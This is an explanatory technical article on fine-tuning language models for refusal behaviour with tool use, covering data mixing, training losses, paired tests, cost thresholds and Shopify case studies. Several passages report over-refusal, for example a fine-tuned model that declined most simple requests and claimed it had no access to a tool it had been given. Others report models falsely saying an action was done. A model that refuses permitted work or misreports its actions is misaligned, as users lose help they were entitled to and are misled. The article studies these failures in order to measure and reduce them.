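# Mixing data sources when fine-tuning a model for targeted refusal behaviour

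## Background on fine-tuning, refusals and the three data sources

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Companies that build products on language models use it to change how a model behaves, such as which requests it declines, when it calls other software, and whether it cites the documents behind an answer. A developer who wants a model to decline certain requests will usually combine three kinds of data. General data consists of broad instruction, chat and tool-use examples. Production logs are records of what real users asked a deployed system, along with its responses and tool calls. Synthetic targeted examples are ones that another model generates to teach one chosen behaviour.

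Mixing the three data sources is difficult because "refusal" covers several behaviours with different justifications, and a mix can contain opposite responses to almost the same request. Examples from all three sources also adjust the same weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output.

### A support assistant with two tools

Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant built on a language model. The assistant has two tools, which are ordinary software functions that the model can call by writing text. `lookup_order` takes an order number and returns the order's status and expected delivery date. `search_documents` takes a query and returns passages from the shop's policies and product manuals. The model has no direct connection to the order database, so the surrounding program runs the function when the model writes a call to it.

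Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, describe the usual arrangement. The developer lists the available tools in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the conversation. When a request needs a tool, the model writes a structured call, usually in JSON, a plain-text format for data. The program intercepts the call, runs the function and passes the result back, and the model then writes its reply to the user. For order 48213 the call might be:

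`{"name": "lookup_order", "arguments": {"order_number": "48213"}}`

Each tool description gives the tool's name, what it does, and its parameters, and marks which parameters are required. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, part of the documentation for a widely used open-source training library, gives an example with a tool that switches lights. The training record holds the request, the call, the returned result and the final reply, and a separate field lists the available tools. That list matters as much as the conversation because, as Ross and colleagues point out, the tools available in deployment may differ from those in training. A model that has learned to call a weather tool must still decline a weather question when it has no such tool.

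Four requests to the shop's assistant need four different responses:

| Request | Right response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Where is order 48213?" | A call to `lookup_order` | The tool fits and the user has supplied its required parameter |
| "Where is my order?" | A follow-up question asking for the order number | The tool fits but the required parameter is missing |
| "Change the delivery address on order 48213." | A refusal that points to the staff who can do it | `lookup_order` reads orders and cannot alter them |
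| "How long do I have to return unopened headphones?" | An answer that cites the returns policy | A passage from `search_documents` states the period |

The address change is a near-miss example, meaning a request that comes with a tool on the same subject, but one that cannot fulfil it. It names the same order as the first request and comes with the same tools. A model can get it wrong by looking up the order needlessly, calling an address-changing tool that does not exist, or telling the customer that it has made the change. On the second request, the model might instead invent an order number. The fourth request requires a search and then an answer, and the citation is correct only if the cited passage supports the answer.

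### Three kinds of refusal, and the follow-up question

von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, count a response as a refusal when it declines an instruction wholly or in part. Their title gives the main division, between things a model should not do and things it cannot do. They also separate two questions that are easy to run together. One function, $r(S, I, O)$, takes the system prompt $S$, the conversation $I$ and the response $O$, and returns 1 if the response is a refusal. Another, $\hat{r}(S, I)$, sees only the prompt and the conversation and predicts whether a refusal *should* occur. A classifier can find refusals in a shop's records with the first. Deciding which of them were correct needs something like the second, and that depends on the shop's policy and on what its tools can do.

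For an assistant with tools and documents, "cannot" needs a further split, which leaves three kinds.

In a safety refusal, the assistant declines a request because it is harmful. For example, a user who wants to be waiting at a former partner's door might give the partner's order number and ask when the parcel will arrive. The assistant should decline even though the lookup tool could supply the date.

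In a capability refusal, the system declines a request because it has no tool or function that can carry it out. The address change is an example. The request is unobjectionable, and the right response changes once the shop adds a tool that edits orders.

In an evidence refusal, the model declines because neither the supplied documents nor its own knowledge supports an answer. For example, a customer might ask whether a kettle's lid contains a particular plastic when the manual doesn't cover it. The search tool has worked correctly, but its results don't support an answer. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) examine a similar behaviour, which they call knowledge-based refusal. They build prompts from shared templates, such as a request for somebody's phone number. The model should decline if the person is fictional, because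 there is nothing to know, or if the person is real and the number is private, because it ought not to help. The two replies can read almost alike, though researchers have mostly studied them in separate literatures and with different tests.

It is useful to separate the three kinds of refusal because they depend on different facts. A capability refusal depends on the tool list and an evidence refusal depends on the retrieved passages, while a safety refusal should usually still apply if either changes. If a training example is labelled only "refusal", the label doesn't specify which of these the model was supposed to respond to, and the model can learn to apologise without learning when it should refuse.

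Published classifications disagree on where to put requests with missing information. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, group prompts under safety and content policy, capability limits, underspecification and over-refusal, so they count an incomplete request as an occasion for non-compliance. Ross and colleagues treat asking a follow-up question as a different response from saying that the system is unable to answer. The division Ross and colleagues use is better for tool use. An assistant can answer "Where is my order?" once the customer supplies the missing information in the next message, so a model that learned to decline the request would fail a customer the tool could have helped.

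Over-refusal is declining a request that the assistant should have fulfilled. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine computing question that contains the word "kill". The term also applies outside safety. An assistant is over-refusing if it declines to look up order 48213, or if it says it lacks information when it has been given the returns policy.

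### How the training works

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example responses. For each example the trainer computes the probability that the model gives to each successive token of the desired response, and adjusts the weights to raise it. The quantity to be minimised, the loss, is the average negative log-probability of the assistant's tokens:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})
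$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, including the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the user's request. $A$ is the set of positions that the assistant wrote. A token that the model already gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so unexpected tokens dominate the sum.

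Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* documentation writes the loss as a sum over tokens and logs the average. Restricting it to the assistant's messages is a setting that the developer turns on for conversational data. In a tool-use example the restricted loss covers the structured call and the final reply; the user's words and the returned result serve as context only. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* describes a finer control, a weight of 0 or 1 on each assistant message, so that a poor early reply can stay in the conversation without becoming something to imitate. (OpenAI is winding down the service that the guide was written for: according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, existing customers lose the ability to start new fine-tuning jobs on January 6, 2027. The advice on data applies elsewhere.)

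This loss has no term for whether a response was right, so if an old record has the assistant promising to change an address, SFT makes that promise more likely. OpenAI gives a similar case, in which a model offers to schedule a meeting but has no means of doing so, and advises developers to check whether their own examples taught it to. The loss is also averaged over tokens. When a trainer averages across a whole batch, a 300-token answer contributes twenty times as many terms as a 15-token refusal, so a behaviour's share of the examples can differ from its share of the training signal.

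SFT shows the model what to write and never what to avoid. Preference optimisation trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked better than the other. For the address change, the chosen response might be a refusal that directs the customer to staff, and the rejected one a pointless call to `lookup_order`. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), whose loss Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation gives as

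$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right)\right]
$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a reference model, usually the same model as it stood after SFT. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls the strength of the preference signal. The loss falls as the gap between the two responses widens relative to the reference. In practice, the documentation notes, this typically happens because the rejected response becomes less likely rather than because the chosen one becomes more so. Reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO) adds a degree. Sun, Zhang and colleagues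 (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, explain that DPO learns only which response is better, while RPO also uses a separate scoring model's estimate of how much better, and trains the gap to match that estimate. Preference optimisation normally follows SFT.

Either kind of training can adjust every weight in the model, or keep those weights fixed and train a small set of added ones, such as a LoRA adapter. For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, replace the output $W_0x$ with $W_0x + BAx$, where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. Because $r$ is small, $A$ and $B$ hold few weights. With $r = 4$, the adapter for a square matrix with 12,288 rows holds about 98,000 weights, compared with about 151 million in the matrix itself. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves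 like the original. After training, the developer can add $BA$ into $W_0$, which leaves the model as fast as before, or keep the adapter separate and swap it for another.

### What each source supplies

General data is meant to preserve the model's existing abilities, which training on a narrow set of examples can erode. Ross and colleagues added generic datasets to the tool-use examples for every model they trained, to preserve instruction following, chat and question answering. The shop's general data might include summaries, arithmetic and calls to tools that the shop does not own.

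Production logs supply the real distribution of requests, including how often customers misspell product names, leave out order numbers or put two questions in one message. They also contain the shop's actual tool descriptions and tool results. OpenAI advises developers to keep training examples in the format the model will receive in use, and unaltered logs from the current system already have that format. However, the logged responses come from the system the developer is trying to improve, and may include few correct refusals.

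Synthetic targeted examples supply behaviour that the other sources show too seldom. A model can generate them to specification. To produce near-misses, Ross and colleagues gave a model a tool's description and asked for a related question that the tool could not answer. For requests that need a follow-up question, they had it rewrite a complete request with one required detail left out. The developer knows the intended response to each synthetic case in advance, but seldom does for logged requests. However, customers may not write like the synthetic examples, and the cases may not come up in the proportions generated.

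In SFT the trainer pools all three. If $w_G$, $w_P$ and $w_S$ are the shares of assistant tokens that come from general data, production logs and synthetic examples, the pooled loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}(\theta) = w_G\,\mathcal{L}_G(\theta) + w_P\,\mathcal{L}_P(\theta) + w_S\,\mathcal{L}_S(\theta)
$$

with the same $\theta$ in every term.

### Why one set of weights makes the sources interact

Training a neural network on one example changes weights that it also uses to respond to every other request. Teaching a model to refuse some requests can therefore change how it responds to others.

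A short calculation shows where the effect goes. Take one small training step, of size $\eta$, on request $x$ with response $y$. To a first approximation, the log-probability of giving that same response to a different request $x'$ changes by

$$
\Delta \log p_\theta(y \mid x') \approx \eta\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)
$$

Each gradient $\nabla_\theta$ measures how the log-probability would change with a small change in each weight. Their product is large when the same weight changes would make $y$ more likely for both requests, and near zero when the two requests depend on the weights in unrelated ways. Lu and colleagues give a more detailed version for the first token of the response, because later tokens depend heavily on how a response begins. They use it to explain over-refusal in safety training, in which a refusal learned on a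 harmful prompt becomes more likely on harmless prompts that the model processes similarly.

The argument does not depend on harm, so it should also apply to the shop, although the amount of spread there would have to be measured. A synthetic refusal of "Change the delivery address on order 48213" is likely to make the model refuse "When will order 48213 be delivered?" more often, because both requests concern the delivery of the same order and have the same tools in the prompt. Logged examples of successful lookups have the opposite effect, and make the model more likely to attempt a lookup when asked to change the address. Similarly, examples of cited answers can make the model more likely to give a citation when the search found nothing useful. An adapter does not isolate these effects, because the same $A$ and $B$ act on every request.

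Two requests are similar here if the model processes them in similar ways, which may not match how similar they seem to a person. The model can process two requests similarly even when they differ in one decisive word, and its response to each then depends partly on the training examples for the other.

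## Building the tests before training

Training a model to refuse one request can make it refuse similar requests that it should fulfil. A test made up only of requests to refuse cannot detect this, because a model that refused everything would pass. The developer also needs to test similar requests that the model should fulfil, and to check that the tool use that worked before fine-tuning still works. Running all of these tests before fine-tuning gives a baseline for later results.

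### Writing down the right response

Each test item for the shop's assistant should include the system prompt, the tool list, the conversation and any retrieved passages, because the right response depends on more than the request. It should also record the right action (a tool call, a follow-up question, an answer or a refusal), the kind of refusal if there is one, and the fact that decides the action. For "Change the delivery address on order 48213", this record would be "capability refusal; no tool edits orders". If the shop later adds a tool that edits orders, the person who maintains the tests can use the recorded fact to find the entries to change.

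The shop also has to decide whether borderline behaviour counts as an error. For example, the model might make a needless but harmless order lookup before correctly declining to change the address.

Published tests disagree on how a model should respond when a function or parameter that the task needs is missing. The standard benchmark of tool use, *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025), includes conversations of both kinds. Liu and Han (2026), in *Asking Earns Nothing*, report that BFCL's task definition expects a clarifying question or a plain-text follow-up in both cases. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026) uses a different rule for the same conversations, under which the model should refuse if the function is missing and ask if the parameter is. An early draft of that rubric relied on BFCL's own reference calls, and the researchers had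 to rerun their full audit after a pilot exposed the discrepancy.

### Pairing each refusal with a request to fulfil

*AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of when agents should hold back, consists of pairs of tasks that differ in exactly one input. In one task the agent should act. In its twin, the single change makes acting incorrect, harmful or unjustified, and the agent should refuse or ask. The shop can build pairs the same way:

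| What differs | Refuse or ask | Fulfil |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | "Change the delivery address on order 48213", with the two existing tools | The same request, with an `update_address` tool added |
| Requested action | "Change the delivery address on order 48213" | "When will order 48213 be delivered?" |
| Retrieved passages | A question about the plastic in a kettle's lid, with a manual that doesn't cover it | The same question, with a passage that lists the lid's materials |
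| Purpose | A user wants to be at a former partner's door when the parcel arrives | A user wants to be at home when their own parcel arrives |
| Required parameter | "Where is my order?" | "Where is order 48213?" |

The customer's words are identical in both halves of the tool-list pair, so a model that has learned to refuse any mention of changing an address will fail it.

*AgentAbstain* pairs each task the model should complete with one it should abstain from, and reports the share of pairs in which the model gets both right. A model that refuses everything scores zero on this measure, even though it gets half the tasks right. The benchmark also reports how often a model correctly abstains when it has completed the other task in the pair, so that it gets no credit for declining work it could not have done.

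Liu and Han found that BFCL already contains such pairs, because its authors made the incomplete conversations by deleting one value or function from complete ones. They score a model by

$$
\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\Pr[\text{acts} \mid \text{request complete}] + \Pr[\text{holds back} \mid \text{information removed}]\Big)
$$

where acting means attempting a call that changes something, such as placing an order. Lookups don't count. A model that always acts scores 50%, as does one that never acts.

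The pairs can be faulty. Liu and Han checked 231 pairs by hand, without looking at any model's output, and discarded eight. In one of these, the "incomplete" request was identical to the complete one, and in another the user had stated the missing value earlier in the conversation. A further 27 pairs mixed a blocked step with a permitted one. In one, the user asked to lock a car's doors and engage its parking brake when only the locking function was missing. The shop's customers will also make mixed requests. For example, "Change the address on order 48213 and tell me when it will arrive" needs a refusal and a lookup in the same reply.

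The test pairs must stay out of the training data, and preferably their tools should too. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) split 1,930 tasks from BFCL so that no function name appeared in both the training and test sets. This left only 57 to 132 tasks in each test set. A shop with two tools cannot hold one back from training, but it can write test items around invented tools that don't appear in the training data.

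### The regression set and the untrained model

A regression set contains requests that the current model already handles well, so a lower score after training suggests damage. For the shop, it would include order lookups with misspellings, policy searches, messages that need two calls, and conversations in which the order number arrives late. It also needs material from outside the shop. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, trained one small model that solved 99% of test tasks resembling its training data, but its accuracy on BFCL's author-written calls fell from 88.0% to 31.4%, a drop that their own tests did not detect.

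The baseline matters because models' scores vary widely before training. *TOUMAII* (2026) measured a three-billion-parameter Granite model on BFCL before training it on separate 50,000-example slices of tool-calling data. Its irrelevance detection was 76.0% before training and between 65.8% and 77.9% afterwards. A developer who saw only the 77.9% might credit the training with a skill the model mostly had already.

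Small test sets can also produce apparent changes. In the same results, relevance detection (making a call when a tool fits) rose from 81.25% to 87.5% on some slices. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a documentation page for a model-testing toolkit, lists 16 prompts in that category, so the gain is one prompt. The standard error of a measured rate $p$ on $n$ independent items is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a recall near 86%, a test set of 400 requests that the model should refuse gives a 95% margin of error of about ±3.4 points, and one of 100 gives about ±7.

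The prompts, decoding settings and parser should stay the same before and after training. Liu and Han cite a case where changing only the software layer that serves the model raised a BFCL score from 0.00 to 0.96.

### The measures

Every response to a test item falls into one of four counts. Let $a$ be the requests that the model rightly refused, $b$ those it wrongly refused, $c$ those it should have refused but did not, and $d$ those it rightly did not refuse. Then

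$$
\text{refusal recall} = \frac{a}{a+c}, \qquad
\text{refusal precision} = \frac{a}{a+b}, \qquad
\text{over-refusal rate} = \frac{b}{b+d}.
$$

Recall is the share of necessary refusals that the model makes, and precision is the share of its refusals that are correct. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the over-refusal rate for safety, which is the proportion of harmless prompts that a model wrongly rejects. They point out that a model that rejected every prompt would be useless. The shop should compute these figures separately for safety, capability and evidence refusals, since a pooled average can hide a failure in one of them.

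Two more measures cover tool use. Tool-call accuracy is how often the model calls the right function with the right arguments when a request needs a call. Irrelevance detection is how often the model makes no call when no tool fits the request. It resembles refusal recall, but it also counts responses in which the model asks a pointless question or invents an answer instead of refusing.

### Setting the refusal threshold from costs

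A model will often be unsure whether it can meet a request, and the developer has to decide how much doubt justifies a refusal. Let $p$ be the probability that the request cannot be met, $C_R$ the cost of a wrong refusal and $C_A$ the cost of a wrong answer. Refusing is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)C_R$. Going ahead has an expected cost of $pC_A$. Refusing is cheaper when

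$$
(1-p)\,C_R < p\,C_A
\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad
p > \frac{C_R}{C_R + C_A}.
$$

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* implicitly treats them as equal in its BFCL experiment, where a correct call scores 1, an incorrect call scores -1 and no call scores 0. If falsely telling a customer that an address has changed is four times as bad as sending them to staff needlessly, the threshold drops to 0.2. Shopify, which trained a model to turn merchants' requests into database queries, calls a hallucinated answer the worst outcome, which puts the threshold below 0.5. A single threshold would be wrong for most tools. A needless order lookup, for example, does almost no harm, so the assistant should go ahead with one even when it probably won't help.

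The assistant's third option is to ask a follow-up question. If asking carries a penalty of $C_Q$ and the reply settles whether to refuse, asking is best when $C_Q$ is below both $(1-p)C_R$ and $pC_A$. With $C_R = 1$, $C_A = 4$ and $C_Q = 0.4$, the assistant should go ahead when $p$ is below 0.1, ask when it is between 0.1 and 0.6, and refuse above that. Many requests that would have been refused for crossing the 0.2 threshold now get a question instead. This applies only if the customer's reply could change the decision, which it can't when the assistant lacks a tool the request needs.

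The hard part is estimating $p$. A developer can train a separate classifier, or compare the probabilities that the model gives to a refusal and to other responses. Either estimate needs checking against labelled requests: of those that receive 0.2, about one in five should turn out to be impossible. A fine-tuned model that simply writes its reply has no threshold to adjust, but the costs can still decide between two trained versions. If a share $\pi$ of requests should be refused, a model with recall $r$ and over-refusal rate $f$ has an average refusal-related cost per request of

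$$
\pi(1-r)\,C_A + (1-\pi)\,f\,C_R .
$$

### Why half the refusals can be wrong

Most requests to a working product can be met, which makes even a low over-refusal rate expensive. Shopify reported "refusal accuracy" of 86.3% and a false-positive rate of 4.6%. It did not define refusal accuracy, so reading it as recall is an assumption. Applied to 10,000 requests of which 500 should be refused, these rates give:

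| | Model refuses | Model does not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 500 requests to refuse | 432 | 68 |
| 9,500 requests to fulfil | 437 | 9,063 |

Half of the roughly 869 refusals are wrong. Even perfect recall would raise precision only to 53%, so the conclusion hardly depends on the assumed recall. Reaching 90% precision at that recall would require an over-refusal rate of about 0.5%.

Precision is $r\pi / (r\pi + f(1-\pi))$, where $r$ is recall, $f$ is the over-refusal rate and $\pi$ is the share of requests that should be refused. With Shopify's rates, precision is 95% on a test split equally between requests to refuse and requests to fulfil, but 16% when only one request in a hundred should be refused. Precision on a balanced set of pairs is therefore a poor guide to precision in a live product. The developer should measure recall and over-refusal, estimate $\pi$ from real traffic, and calculate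 precision from all three. The requests to fulfil in the pairs are deliberately difficult, so they will probably exaggerate over-refusal on ordinary requests, and the developer should also test a random sample of those.

A model may still be worth having even if half of its refusals are wrong. In the example, it prevents 432 wrong answers but makes 437 wrong refusals, so it does about as well as a model that never refuses if the two errors are equally bad. If a wrong refusal counts as 1 penalty point and a wrong answer as 4, the total penalty falls from 2,000 points with no refusals to about 710.

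### What BFCL and When2Call measure

BFCL mainly tests whether a model makes the right call. Its scorer parses each call into a tree of function name and arguments and compares it with a reference, so details like spacing don't affect the score. The benchmark's authors wrote some of the prompts, and the "live" ones come from users. Other categories cover parallel calls, long conversations, memory and web search. EvalScope lists 240 author-written irrelevance prompts and 884 live ones.

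In EvalScope's sample irrelevance item, the user requests the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5, but the only tool available is a body-mass calculator. The right reply is 25 square metres, which needs no tool. BFCL's scorer gives the same credit for that answer, a wrong number or an apology, so a high irrelevance score does not show that a model refuses well. The mismatch between tool and request is also easy to spot. In the BFCL categories that *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* used, none of the 508 single-tool items needed a call, so a system could do well partly by counting tools. Removing those items lowered the balanced accuracy of the paper's best selector (the average of its accuracy on requests that need a call and on those that don't) from 81.9% to 76.8%.

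Liu and Han found a different gap in the long conversations, where the scorer skips the turn on which information is missing. The simulated user follows a fixed script and cannot answer questions, so a model that asks again on a later turn can fail the item. When they added one line telling OpenAI's gpt-5.4 to act rather than ask, its official score rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, depending on the category, but its accuracy at deciding when to act did not detectably change. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) compared the verdicts of BFCL and three other tool benchmarks with human judgements of whether the user's objective had been met. Liu and Han quote its overall disagreement rate as 18.5%.

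When2Call, a benchmark by Ross and colleagues, tests what a model does instead of calling a tool. It has 3,652 questions, each with four prepared responses: a direct answer, a tool call, a follow-up question and a statement that the model is unable to answer. The model's choice is the response it gives the highest probability, adjusted for length. When a model's probabilities aren't available, it writes its own reply, and another model classifies that reply.

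Their detailed results show how much lower refusal recall can be than irrelevance detection. Given 1,295 questions that no offered tool could answer, Qwen 2.5 72B avoided a tool call on 817, or 63%. It chose "unable to answer" on only 56, a refusal recall of 4%. It chose a follow-up question on 599, though no extra detail would have helped, and an invented answer on 162.

When2Call doesn't check a call's arguments, and it covers neither safety refusals nor questions about retrieved documents. Ross and colleagues chose questions that need a tool, so a direct answer always counts as wrong, and the benchmark cannot detect a model that refuses arithmetic it could do unaided. The questions are synthetic and in English, and a manual check found faults in 9 of 50 written for the "unable to answer" category. Scoring against prepared wording can also underrate a model that has learned to phrase its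 refusals differently, so Ross and colleagues recommend scoring written replies where possible.

### Two scoring traps

A scorer that treats any answer without a recognisable call as a refusal will also give credit for malformed calls. Kovalenko and Redchych tested Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and it scored 100% on BFCL's irrelevance prompts and 0% on every category that needs a call, because BFCL's decoder found no call in any of its answers. Most of the answers were prose, typically with the call written out as Python code. With a more lenient decoder, irrelevance detection fell to 87.5% and accuracy on author-written calls rose to 24.7%. If the shop's assistant prints a malformed `lookup_order` call on the customer's screen, it has neither looked up the order nor refused, so the tests should count such output as a separate kind of error.

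A model that refuses everything also gets a good irrelevance score. The model whose call accuracy fell to 31.4% declined 230 of the 240 author-written irrelevance prompts (95.8%), compared with 88.8% for the untrained model. It also made no call on 374 of 400 simple requests that needed one, and 255 of those responses stated that the model had no access to the tool it had just been given. Plain accuracy can be misleading in the same way when one class dominates. On the BFCL tasks in *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*, a rule that never calls a tool had a plain accuracy of 69% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. Irrelevance detection should always be reported with tool-call accuracy from the same run.

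### Where current models stand

Liu and Han's results from October 2026 give the clearest recent picture of whether models know when to act. These are five of the seven models they scored on 223 pairs, in per cent:

| Model | Acts when request is complete | Holds back when information is missing | Decision accuracy | Official BFCL score on the incomplete items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 83.4 | 78.0 | 80.7 | 32.7 |
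| gemma-4-31B-it | 97.8 | 59.2 | 78.5 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.7 | 66.8 | 78.3 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.8 | 56.5 | 77.1 | 58.7 |
| gemma-4-E4B-it | 83.4 | 52.0 | 67.7 | 22.9 |

Even gpt-5.4, no longer OpenAI's newest model, attempted a consequential action on 22% of the incomplete requests. The margins of error for the top four models overlap. Qwen3.6-27B ranks first on the official score and gpt-5.4 ranks sixth of the seven, mostly because of how they perform on the other turns.

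Irrelevance detection varies much more. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) compares models on an earlier version of BFCL, where their scores ranged from 36.3% to 94.2% on author-written prompts and from 29.0% to 85.3% on live ones. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) reports how well 14 models made function calls on a 309-item selection from BFCL. When choosing among several functions, they averaged 95.4% on author-written prompts and 73.1% on live ones, which suggests that a shop should build its regression set from real customers' wording.

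In the published When2Call results, GPT-4-Turbo scored 64.3% and GPT-4o scored 61.3%, though both models have long been superseded. Their order reverses on BFCL's irrelevance prompts, where GPT-4o scored 83.8% and GPT-4-Turbo scored 35.6%, so a developer's choice of base model could depend on which benchmark they use.

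## Using production logs and resolving contradictory labels

Production logs are a better guide to what users ask than to how a model should respond. The responses include the current model's mistakes, and whoever prepared the logs for training has usually removed some conversations. Two models behind Sidekick, the assistant for merchants who use Shopify's online shop software, illustrate the value of logs and the problems with them. Shopify's engineers trained one model before they had any logs and the other on logs that contained no refusals.

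### Shopify's Flow agent

Shopify Flow lets merchants automate routine jobs by combining a trigger, conditions and an action, for example to email the warehouse when a large order arrives. Shopify wanted Sidekick to build these workflows from plain-English requests, but the company had not launched the feature, so it had no conversations to learn from. Its engineers instead worked backwards from workflows that merchants had built by hand. They sampled workflows that had run in the past week, used only merchants with at least two qualifying workflows, and limited repeats to keep the types varied. A stronger language model then wrote a request that could have led to each workflow. The engineers spent most of their effort building the series of tool calls that an ideal agent would have made in response. They then fine-tuned the model Qwen3-32B on the results.

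Flow stores workflows in its own JSON-based format, which is unlike most of a model's original training data. The engineers had the model write Python instead, then translated it into Flow's format. With the same training examples, this raised syntactic correctness (whether the workflow is free of errors) by 22 points and semantic correctness (whether it does what the merchant wanted) by 13 points.

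The model then reached parity on the offline benchmarks, which included 300 hand-written examples. But when Shopify gave it 1% of live traffic, merchants turned on its workflows 35% less often than the existing prompt-based agent's. They asked for things the synthetic data did not cover, such as changes to existing workflows, email settings and connections to other companies' software. Some had questions about Flow and didn't want a workflow.

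Working backwards from finished workflows made some of these gaps likely, because building the workflow was always the right response to the synthetic request. The method also could not have produced an impossible request, so a developer who uses it needs another source of refusals. The 35% is only a rough measure of quality, because Shopify found the activation rate noisy and dependent on merchants' behaviour.

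The engineers looked for weak spots by building a language-model judge, tuning it on human ratings of hundreds of conversations, and tagging each workflow by its triggers, conditions and actions. Email workflows accounted for 25% of the failures, and varied condition patterns accounted for another 16%. They added examples to cover the gaps, including workflow editing, and the new agent caught up with the old one in two weeks.

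### Real formats and real frequencies

Small differences between the training data and the live system also hurt the Flow agent. The training data called one tool `flow_app_agent_task_search`, while the live system called it `task_search`. Accuracy improved when the engineers removed the prefix. Performance dropped when the system prompt listed the tools in a different order, or when a tool's JSON result had its fields in a different order or included an extra field.

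Logs record these details correctly, but only as of the date of the conversation. If the online shop from the earlier examples renames `lookup_order` or adds a field to its result, a model trained on last month's logs will learn the old format. The developer then has to rewrite or drop the old conversations. Shopify had to update its training data every time the product team changed a tool description.

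Old requests can lose value too. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger on user traffic. Part of this was reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own responses and training favours those that score well. Meta trained one model on prompts from the latest version's traffic and another on prompts from earlier versions. In a live comparison, the model trained on recent prompts scored 10.6% higher on engagement depth, the paper's measure of how much active users engage.

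Preparing logs for training usually changes the proportions of different requests. Nie and colleagues removed prompts that were close to one another in an embedding space, a numerical map of meaning. They also capped each character at 3% of the conversations and made at least 10% of the samples first turns. These steps stop a popular topic from dominating. The shop should therefore take a random sample of the logs before any such step and use it to estimate what share of requests need a refusal.

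Removing similar prompts is particularly risky when training refusals. A model should look up the answer to "Check the delivery date on order 48213" but refuse "Change the delivery date on order 48213". An embedding model may place the two requests so close together that the software deletes one as a near-duplicate, although the fine-tuned model would learn more from the pair than from either request alone.

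### Why the segmentation logs had no refusals

In Shopify's other project, on customer segmentation, a model turned descriptions such as "customers who spent $500 or more last month" into queries in the company's own query language. The training data was tens of thousands of de-identified production queries, all successful, with no refusals. When a merchant asked for customers who are doctors, the model wrote a query that ran and returned nobody. Shopify doesn't store customers' occupations, so the merchant got the false impression that none of their customers were doctors.

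Shopify's account suggests that the training set lacked refusals because of how its queries were selected. Every query had already passed an evaluation, which would have screened out any failure it recognised. Shopify treats the lack of refusals as unavoidable, and writes that production data "cannot contain the failures you're trying to train away". But some failures probably got through the evaluation. The doctors query ran without an error, and Shopify later found requests that had counted as successes in production but that human annotators had marked for refusal. If the annotators were right, the training data contained those failures, labelled as successes.

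Shopify's later work uses production failures directly. Shopify has an agent that answers merchants' questions by querying store data, and it searches the agent's traffic for conversations that a judge scores low. Several models criticise each conversation, and an arbiter merges the criticisms into a single instruction. The system then replays the conversation with that instruction inserted before the user's message. If the replay scores well, it becomes training data, and if not, a person corrects it. *Model Optimization Flywheel*, a July 2026 talk by McNamara, Mazza-Anthony and Sun, describes a similar process. Toloka, the annotation company that labelled Shopify's data, also reviews conversations that merchants marked with a thumbs-down.

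The company's claim is therefore true only of correct responses. The logs of a model that has never learned to refuse will contain impossible requests, but no correct refusals to copy. Somebody has to find those requests and supply the right response.

Users give limited help with finding incorrect refusals. Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, studied an internal NVIDIA assistant that serves more than 30,000 employees and receives about 2,000 different queries a week. Their dataset held 729 thumbs-up ratings, plus 495 thumbs-down ratings from the first three months. One user who gave a thumbs-down had asked how many vacation days NVIDIA Canada has, and the assistant had replied that it didn't have enough information. The company's policies contained the answer, but a router had sent the question to the part of the system that handles holiday calendars. Anyone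 who saw only the request and the reply could have mistaken this for a correct evidence refusal.

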